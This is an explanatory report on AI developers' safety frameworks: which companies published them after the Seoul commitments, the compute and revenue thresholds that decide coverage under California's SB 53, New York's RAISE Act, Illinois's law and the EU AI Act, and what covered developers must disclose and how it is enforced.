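# Extending safety framework duties to AI developers that lacked voluntary frameworks

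## What are AI safety frameworks, and who had published one before the law required it?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, test for and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023, and other developers followed. At first, no law required any of them to publish one. A company decides what goes into a voluntary framework and may change or drop it at will.

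Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require frameworks from developers above set thresholds of computing power or revenue. For companies that had published frameworks since 2023, such a law mostly makes an existing practice mandatory. The effect is harder to judge for companies that had published late, in little detail or not at all, because it depends on what they had in place on 1 January 2026, when California's requirement took effect.

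### A danger, a test and a response

Developers use different names for these documents, though the contents differ less than the names. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides what a framework should contain into four parts. First, the developer identifies the risks, including ones that nobody has listed yet, and works out how each could lead to harm. Second, it sets how much risk it will accept and chooses measurements that show when a model is nearing that limit. Third, it specifies its safeguards. Fourth, it establishes who makes the decisions and who checks them.

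Much of this rests on what the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an if-then commitment, in which a developer commits to taking a certain step if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. Anthropic's rule on weapons is a good example. The research organisation METR, which introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, reproduces the rule's wording in the March edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

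- **The danger** is a model that could significantly help people with only a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **The test** compares what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic assumes that they have money and up to a year, but no special expertise at the start.
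- **The response**, if the model does give such help, is a stricter set of standards for releasing the model and for guarding its weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need in order to run a copy.

Commitments like this one have already led companies to strengthen their safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each did so for new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). None of the three had to show first that its model was dangerous.

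The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for released models. Only nine contain capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that trigger a response; those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not. Eight include conditions under which the developer would halt development. Having a framework is therefore a fairly easy standard to meet, and a count of frameworks measures only how many have been published.

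### From one framework to twelve

The early adopters were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind had its own framework by May 2024, when governments and companies met in Seoul for an AI summit.

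The number of companies committed to safety frameworks rose from three to sixteen at the AI Seoul Summit. The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves an unofficial copy of the text. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025.

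The text is demanding for a voluntary agreement. Signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. They also had to state in advance what they would do when a model reached a threshold, which in the extreme case meant not developing or deploying it at all. They agreed to explain publicly how outsiders, such as governments and academics, take part in assessing the risks. But the companies could let their approaches "evolve" if they publicly explained why, and the text sets no consequence for missing a deadline.

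Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. They were NVIDIA, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025).

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed three frameworks in August 2024 and noted a relevant policy from Magic, a small coding-model company. The March 2025 edition listed twelve, and the December 2025 edition listed twelve from the same companies. Nearly all the growth therefore came in the months around the Paris deadline. However, the document from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was only a draft in March; the finished version is dated 20 August 2025 in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025).

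California's governor signed the state's statute, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, after all twelve companies had published, so the signed act cannot have caused any of these first publications. Other legislation may still have influenced them, since the EU's AI Act had entered into force in 2024 and any company with European customers could see duties coming. But a cluster of the documents appeared around the date the companies had promised to meet in the Seoul commitments, which suggests that those commitments prompted them more than any statute did.

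### Who had published by the end of 2025

The table sorts the developers by when they published their first complete framework. Where the exact day is uncertain, it gives the earliest date on which the document is known to have been public, so a framework listed as "by March 2025" may have appeared some months earlier.

| Group | Developer | First publication | Joined the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
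| Early adopters | Anthropic | September 2023 | May 2024 |
| | OpenAI | Late 2023 (beta version) | May 2024 |
| | Google DeepMind | By May 2024 | May 2024 (as Google) |
| Late adopters | Magic | By August 2024 | February 2025 |
| | Cohere | February 2025 | May 2024 |
| | Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | By March 2025 | May 2024 |
| | NVIDIA | By March 2025 | February 2025 |
| | xAI | Draft February 2025; complete August 2025 | May 2024 |
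| Partial cases | IBM, Samsung | Related documents only | May 2024 |
| Non-publishers | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | None | May 2024 |
| | 01.AI, MiniMax | None | February 2025 |
| | Alibaba, DeepSeek | None | Never |

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online index of published frameworks, identifies the six signatories that have not published one. Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI are Chinese, Mistral is French, Inflection is American, and the Technology Innovation Institute is a research body in Abu Dhabi. METR treats IBM and Samsung separately. IBM summarised its existing governance practices without producing a framework for severe risks, while Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither document is quite what the Seoul text describes, though both companies evidently responded to it.

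Of the twenty signatories, twelve published a framework, two published a related document and six published nothing. Among the original sixteen, ten published a framework, two published a related document and four published nothing. Judged only by publication, this is a respectable result for a promise without penalties.

Companies do worse under stricter tests. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the signatories against the full wording of the promise just after the Paris deadline and found that most had failed to meet every component. It named Meta and xAI alongside Mistral, so a company could publish a framework and still fall short. It is harder still to establish whether companies do what their frameworks describe. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) tried to assess implementation separately from publication.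 For some published frameworks, the institute could not tell how far the company had implemented them, and where it credited a company with substantial implementation, it relied on the company's own survey answers. Earlier voluntary commitments by AI companies give some reason for doubt. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that companies had kept these commitments unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights.

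DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese developers of leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Neither was among the sixteen companies at Seoul or the four that joined later, so neither had promised there to publish a framework. When the Future of Life Institute compared companies' frameworks in November 2025, it named and dated a document for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but listed none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. Seventeen Chinese companies had made safety pledges through the AI Industry Alliance of China in December 2024, as Bengio and colleagues note. Those pledges were not yet frameworks, though an earlier version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* cited an article on how closely the pledges mirror the Seoul text.

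The non-publishers in the bottom part of the table may have private frameworks, so the lack of a public one does not show that a company has done no planning. Mistral, for example, had signed the EU's Code of Practice by December 2025. Signatories whose models pose what the AI Act calls systemic risks must give the EU's AI Office a framework, but the Code requires them to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

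A published framework also does not put a company ahead of those without one in every respect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on their overall safety practices, gave failing marks to DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI in July 2026.

### From a promise to a duty

California's lawmakers explained why they required frameworks that most of the leading companies were already publishing in the findings that open the statute, California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). They acknowledged that the major developers had voluntarily made frameworks an industry best practice, but said that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to ensure transparency and protect the public. They concluded that reporting had to be mandatory, standardised and objective to give the government and the public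 timely and accurate information.

The Legislature's complaint was narrow. It did not find that the frameworks had failed to prevent some harm or that the early adopters had broken their promises, and it named no company and cited no figures. Still, the METR and Midas Project results fit its description reasonably well, and they suggest two faults that a law might correct. Some developers had published no framework, while others had published frameworks that lacked parts they had promised and were hard to compare with other developers' frameworks.

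SB 53 requires a covered developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The Seoul signatories had already promised most of this. A company that abandons such a promise may lose some reputation, but a covered developer that fails to publish a framework, or departs from the one it published, breaks the law, and the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty. Companies revise their frameworks often (METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's since 2023). SB 53 allows this, but a covered developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

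A legal minimum like this binds every covered developer, but it matters most to those that would otherwise have done less. The 30-day rule on revisions is an example. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had already promised to publish changes before they took effect and to keep a log of them, which is more than the statute requires. In its August 2025 framework, xAI had said only that it intended to publish updates. The rule therefore adds little to what Anthropic had promised but imposes a new obligation on xAI.

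This floor mostly requires disclosure. The statute lists subjects that a framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and the use of outside assessors, and the developer must describe how it approaches each. The statute does not set the thresholds, so two companies with very different tolerances for risk could both comply, and each would be bound to the tolerance it had written down. The Legislature seems to have been aware of this limit. It wrote in its findings that it intended to create more transparency, and that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

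The lawmakers also accepted from the start that the minimum requirements would not cover every developer. They wanted to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In the same findings, they acknowledged that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed. Several of the non-publishers in the table are smaller companies of this kind.

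## Which developers do the compute and revenue thresholds bring in?

The three US state laws require a safety framework only from developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The EU's AI Act sets its compute threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and has no revenue test.

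Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA easily pass the revenue test, as does xAI if its sister companies' revenue is included. Whether the thresholds cover these five depends on how much computing power they have used, which is uncertain. Most developers without published frameworks appear to fall well short of the American compute threshold, and some also fall short on revenue, but several are much closer to the European compute threshold.

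### The tests in each law

The definitions in SB 53, as the California Legislature enacted them, narrow the field in four steps:

- A foundation model is an AI model with broad training data, general outputs and a wide range of possible uses.
- A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train.
- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or has begun to train one.
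- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

Only a large frontier developer must publish a framework.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, as Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and lawmakers then amended it to match California's law. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's thresholds almost word for word. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. Its definition of a "person" includes companies and other nongovernmental organisations, so it may leave out a government research body such as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, one of the non-publishers.

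Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The signed act has the same two thresholds, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but in the version the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duty to publish a framework starts a year later.

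| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold | Framework duty begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | $500 million | 1 January 2028 |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes an expert summary of those grounds, which include the number of parameters, the estimated cost of training, results on capability tests and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users.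 The three state laws have no such alternative, so they don't cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable it is.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a decree. The decree sets it at 10^26 and adds criteria on the state of the technology and the level of risk.

### Counting the operations

Developers rarely publish how much computing power they used to train a model, but outsiders can estimate it from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment). About two of these process the token, and about four work out how to adjust the parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only these active parameters.

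Mistral Large 4, from the French non-publisher Mistral, has 49 billion active parameters. Each token therefore costs about 6 × 49 billion, or 2.94 × 10^11, operations. Dividing each threshold by that cost gives the amount of text at which a model of this size would cross it:

- 10^25 ÷ (2.94 × 10^11) ≈ 34 trillion tokens, for the EU
- 10^26 ÷ (2.94 × 10^11) ≈ 340 trillion tokens, for the three states

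Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. A model with 49 billion active parameters trained on that much text would just cross the European threshold and reach about a tenth of the American one.

A model that uses all its parameters for every token reaches 10^26 operations after far fewer training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and would pass 10^26 at about 41 trillion tokens. Meta used about 15 trillion, for a total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Two companies could therefore train on the same text and build models of similar ability, while only one came under the state laws.

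These sums cover only the original training run. SB 53 also counts the computing power for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, while reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers. If a developer's original run took 6 × 10^25 operations and it then added three rounds of 1.5 × 10^25 each, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26. The latest version would be a frontier model even though no single run reached the 10^26 threshold.

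If the original training run for a model like Mistral's took 10^25 operations, all later training combined would have to take nine times as much for the model to reach the compute threshold. The statute does not specify whether the computing power used to generate trial answers during reinforcement learning counts toward that threshold.

### Unfinished models and other people's models

A developer comes under SB 53 once it has "initiated the training" of a frontier model for which it "has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing power. A company that starts a run planned to exceed 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day. New York uses the same words. The text that the Illinois senate passed covers anyone who "initiates the training" but omits the reference to intention, so it is less clear whether a company halfway through a run is covered there.

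The reference to what the developer itself "has used" also seems to exclude companies that adapt someone else's model. A start-up that downloads a very large open-weight model and fine-tunes it with little compute has not itself used 10^26 operations, so on a natural reading it is not a frontier developer. Trade associations asked lawmakers to state explicitly that the original developer has no duties for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified, but the enacted text contains no such sentence. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

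Compute thresholds are harder to apply to distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a larger one and can transfer much of the larger model's ability for far less computing power. An earlier New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act defined distillation, but the amended act dropped the definition, and the final text of California's law has none. A developer that distils a frontier model now counts only its own training operations toward the threshold.

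### Whose revenue counts, and when

The revenue test counts gross revenue from every line of business, not just AI. It also counts the revenue of affiliates, which SB 53 defines as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it.

Under this rule, xAI passes the revenue test whatever it earned from its AI products, because it combined with the social network X in March 2025 and X's revenue alone was well above $500 million that year. The rule could also matter for DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, runs the hedge fund High-Flyer. If he controls both, the fund's revenue counts towards DeepSeek's total.

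Affiliates' revenue counts toward the revenue threshold, but their computing power does not count toward the compute threshold. A company is a frontier developer only if it has trained a frontier model itself. A minority stake does not ordinarily amount to control, so Amazon does not become a large frontier developer merely by investing in Anthropic. Selling access to other companies' models through a cloud service, as Microsoft and Amazon both do, does not make a company a large frontier developer either.

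The test also uses revenue from the previous year. Suppose a developer has already trained a model above 10^26, and its revenue was $300 million in 2025 and $700 million in 2026. California does not require it to have a framework during 2026, even after that year's revenue passes $500 million, because the test uses 2025 revenue. The duty begins on 1 January 2027. New York's begins the same day, because its act takes effect then and uses the same test. Illinois's framework duty starts in 2028, so the first relevant year there is 2027.

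Headlines about a company's annualised revenue can mislead readers about whether it meets the threshold. A firm whose monthly sales rise steadily over 2026, from a rate of $200 million a year to a rate of $700 million, takes in about $450 million during the year. That total would keep it below the threshold throughout 2027.

### Above the compute threshold but below $500 million

SB 53 still places some duties on smaller frontier developers. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a basic transparency report giving, for example, the release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who raise serious concerns. They do not have to explain how they test for dangerous capabilities or what they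 would do if they found any.

SB 53's civil penalties section applies only to "a large frontier developer", so the Attorney General cannot use it to fine a smaller developer that fails to publish its transparency report or to report an incident. Employees can still sue over retaliation, because the whistleblower provisions have their own remedies. The main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois also cover only large developers. For a developer with under $500 million in revenue, the lighter tier of duties is close to a voluntary standard with some legal protection for staff.

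### How California arrived at $500 million

The compute threshold is older than the revenue test. California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, set its threshold at 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because he argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

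SB 53 nevertheless ended up with a narrower test than the bill the governor had vetoed. The 8 July 2025 version used compute as its only criterion and let the Attorney General redefine the covered developers by regulation from 2027. The committee's July 2025 analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)*, proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million to exempt smaller start-ups. It took the figure from a transparency proposal Anthropic had published that month.

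The amendments of 5 September raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, less than four weeks before the governor signed the bill. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among several changes made in response to opponents. The same amendments removed the Attorney General's power to redefine the covered developers. They also limited the bill to models above the compute threshold, whereas the July version had covered a large developer's foundation models more generally.

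Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million exempted developers that had revenue between those figures and had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The committee named no such company, and there may not have been one. Mistral's revenue was plausibly in that range, but no public evidence puts any of its models above 10^26 operations. The more lasting effect is on growing companies, which can now go from $100 million to $500 million in revenue before they need a safety framework.

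The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected that the bill should consider a model's risk, not its developer's size. They pointed to DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model, and quoted the expert working group that Newsom had convened after his veto, which had given the same example. The principle is sound, but DeepSeek is a poor example of the revenue test's effect, because removing the test would not have brought its V3 model under the bill. By the company's own figures, V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or a thirtieth of the compute threshold.

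The working group had doubts about compute as well. It thought a compute threshold might work best as an easily applied first filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look. SB 53 doesn't provide for that closer look, so a developer whose training compute is below 10^26 operations has no duty to publish a framework, however capable its model is.

New York's original bill covered a developer that had trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million in computing power and had spent over $100 million in total on training such models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how the final version adopted California's scope instead. The two tests differ most for a well-funded start-up with nothing on sale, which could spend billions on training with almost no revenue and would be covered only by the original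 test. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly would have been wider still, since either 10^26 operations or a computing cost above $100 million would have made a model a frontier model.

### Which developers are probably covered

California has published no list of covered developers, and unofficial counts of the models above 10^26 disagree. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, written after the Illinois bill passed in 2026, puts the current number at "only a handful" and says analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The law firm does not name the analysts, but the figures match a 2025 projection by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI models. Epoch AI expected about ten such models by the start of 2026, when SB 53 took effect.

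The higher count is more plausible. If only a handful of models had been above the threshold in mid-2026, the number would have had to grow about sixfold within months to match the forecast the law firm cites alongside it. Epoch AI also estimated that xAI alone had two models above the threshold by mid-2025, Grok 3 and Grok 4. Still, ten is a projection rather than a tally, and there are fewer developers than models because a few companies release most of the largest ones.

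The table below estimates which developers are covered. Where a developer has published a model's size and training data, the compute figure comes from the rule of six operations and leaves out reinforcement learning. The figures are for particular models, some of them old, and a developer's newest model may have used much more compute. The state law column shows whether each developer is likely to be covered in California in 2026. New York and Illinois will apply the same tests once their laws take effect, using later years' revenue.

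| Developer | Training compute of a known model | 2025 revenue with affiliates | State laws | EU compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Unpublished; probably above 10^26 | Above $500 million | Almost certainly covered | Passed |
| xAI | About 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4, Epoch AI's estimate) | Above $500 million | Covered | Passed |
| Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1, 2024) | Above $500 million | Probably covered | Passed |
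| NVIDIA | 1.8 × 10^25 (Nemotron-4, 2024) | Above $500 million | Unknown | Passed |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Above $500 million | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon | Unknown | Above $500 million | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral | Unknown | Probably below $500 million | Probably not covered | Possibly passed |
| Alibaba | 4.8 × 10^24 (Qwen3-235B, 2025) | Above $500 million | Unknown; this model falls short | Possibly passed |
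| DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10^24 (V3, 2024) | Unknown | Probably not covered | Possibly passed |
| Z.ai | 6.8 × 10^24 (GLM-5, 2026) | Below $500 million | Not covered | Possibly passed |
| Moonshot AI | 3.0 × 10^24 (Kimi K2, 2025) | Unknown | Probably not covered | Possibly passed |

xAI is the only late adopter for which the public evidence is strong on both tests. Meta is a reasonable inference, because a model it released in 2024 had already reached more than a third of the threshold and its spending on computing has grown enormously since. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA could each be on either side. All three have the money and the chips to train a model above 10^26, but that does not show that they have done it.

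The four Chinese developers' models in the table would have needed roughly 15 to 33 times as much computing power to come under the state laws. Alibaba's retail and cloud businesses put it far above the revenue threshold, so a single sufficiently large training run would make it a large frontier developer. Z.ai could train the same model and still not be required to have a framework. All four are much closer to the European threshold, and some could cross it with a modest increase in model size or training data.

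### Foreign developers and the Code of Practice

On paper, all of these laws apply regardless of where a company is headquartered. SB 53 has no clause limiting it to Californian companies. Crowell & Moring read the three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major developer in the world. New York's act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Deploying includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so releasing open weights can count too. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market.

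A developer above the European threshold can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter calls for a framework. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had publicly refused to sign in July, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. NVIDIA and the Chinese developers were not on the list either.

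A developer that refuses to sign the Code is still subject to the Act. Meta, which refused, has the same underlying duties as OpenAI but must show in some other way that it meets them. Mistral signed the Code although it had no public framework, and California probably does not require it to have one.

### Proposals to change the thresholds

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year because developers keep using more computing power. But training also becomes more efficient, so a developer may be able to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations. The September committee analysis identified this problem, and the Legislature responded with a yearly review.

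By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must give the Legislature its first recommendations on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The recommendations are meant to keep the definitions focused on models and developers at the frontier and, for the top tier, on well-resourced companies. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training begins if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The present compute test is hard for outsiders to verify, as the number of unknowns in the table suggests. The committee expected that the department could propose criteria beyond compute and revenue, based on what a model can do.

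The department can only advise, and any change to the definition needs a new act. The July version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition directly, but not to include less well-resourced developers or those far behind the frontier. If the Attorney General had found that such developers could create substantial catastrophic risk, that version would have required a prompt proposal to the Legislature, which the enacted law does not require.

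*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to putting California's SB 53 into practice, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute. As late as November 2026, it listed which companies the law should cover among the design choices the state still faced.

New York and Illinois may clear up some of the uncertainty about the present thresholds before California does. From 1 January 2027, both states will require every large frontier developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state to file a statement identifying itself and its main owners. Both will publish the names of developers that file, and those that don't file risk a penalty of $1,000 a day. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA will then have to decide whether they count as large frontier developers.

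## What must a covered developer publish, and who checks it?

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects and to follow it. The developer decides almost everything else about the content. No state agency approves the framework, and the law does not require an outside audit. If a developer does not follow its framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

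The EU's Code of Practice has stricter requirements for a framework's contents, but it lets developers share most of the text only with the regulator. New York will give a state office the power to add reporting rules from 2027, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028.

### The least a developer could write

All ten subjects concern catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature defined narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or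 user. A framework can therefore leave out many harms that people associate with AI, such as discrimination and election disinformation.

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. In the table below, the left column paraphrases the statute's list, and the right column gives an invented example of the shortest text that might satisfy each requirement.

| Subject in SB 53 | Shortest plausible entry |
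|---|---|
| Incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices | Each year we read the main national and international standards and adopt the parts that suit our models. |
| Defining thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them | A model reaches our threshold if it could substantially help a novice make a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a major cyberattack alone or evade our control. Our safety team tests for this before release. |
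| Applying safeguards based on those assessments | If a model reaches the threshold, we add the safeguards we judge necessary. |
| Reviewing assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | The head of safety reviews the tests and safeguards before we release a model or use it widely ourselves. |
| Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards | We use outside assessors when we expect them to add something. |
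| Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures | We update this document after its yearly review or a serious incident. A model counts as substantially modified if its test results change markedly. |
| Securing unreleased model weights | We encrypt unreleased weights and restrict access to staff who need them. |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Staff report incidents to the head of safety, who investigates and informs the state. |
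| Governing the company internally so that staff carry out these processes | The head of safety checks every six months that staff follow this document. |
| Managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight | We test models before using them internally and monitor them for attempts to avoid oversight. |

The whole document would take fewer than 200 words. A company could not simply copy it, because it would also have to do what the document describes, although that would not be very much.

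On outside assessors, for example, the statute requires a developer only to describe how it approaches the use of third parties. A developer could meet that requirement whether it gives an independent laboratory two months with every new model and publishes the findings, or adopts the sentence in the table and never hires anyone. The law firm Latham & Watkins reads the provision the same way in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), calling the item in the California and New York laws "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate".

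A court might still reject a framework this thin. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks, and a judge could decide that a page of general assurances contains no protocols. But the act sets no minimum length or level of detail. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing the law, listed the required level of detail among the choices California still faced in November 2026.

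### Duties that make the text binding

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its own safety framework. If a developer promises in its framework that every frontier model will undergo outside testing, releasing one without that testing is a violation, even though the statute does not require the testing. A developer that had not made that promise could lawfully release the same model, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

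The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review can end with no changes. It must publish and justify any material change within 30 days of making it, so a weaker rule could be in force for weeks before the public learns of it. The act does not prohibit weaker rules or set a standard for the justification. A developer that expects a new model to fail one of its framework's conditions can therefore relax the condition first, as long as it then publishes the change and its reasons.

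A large frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. The wording does not limit this prohibition to official filings, so an executive's blog post could count. The prohibition exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and outsiders learn most about its compliance from this report. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework. It can put this information in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model. Readers can then compare the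 promises in the framework with the developer's account of its tests, although the developer writes both.

Employees can check more than the public can. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that their employer has broken the act and report it to the attorney general. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. But the act doesn't protect an engineer without those responsibilities who notices a violation. That engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

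### What a developer can keep private

A developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 does not require it to send that text to a regulator, and no agency reviews the redactions in advance. The attorney general could seek the unredacted text in an investigation.

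Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It must also report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act exempts the summaries and incident reports from public records requests.

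### The size of the penalty

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies when a developer fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework.

SB 53 as enacted contains neither compulsory audits nor fines of $10 million, though some accounts mention them. New York's law may have added to the confusion. Amendments cut its penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

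California's maximum penalty of $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in just over $500 million. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher of The Midas Project argues that $1 million does little to deter a company as large as OpenAI, which was then valued at $730 billion. The total could be higher if a court counted several violations, but SB 53 does not explain how to count them. A developer that breaks the same promise for six months might have committed one violation or many.

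### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice must justify many of its choices as well as describe them. Its framework must contain:

- the points in a model's development at which the company will run lighter tests, with its reasons for choosing them
- its risk acceptance criteria, including the levels of risk it has defined, with its reasons for setting them there
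- the safeguards it would need once a model reached each level
- estimates of when it expects its models to pass the highest level they have reached so far
- whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed
- who is responsible for managing the risks, and how the company will update the framework

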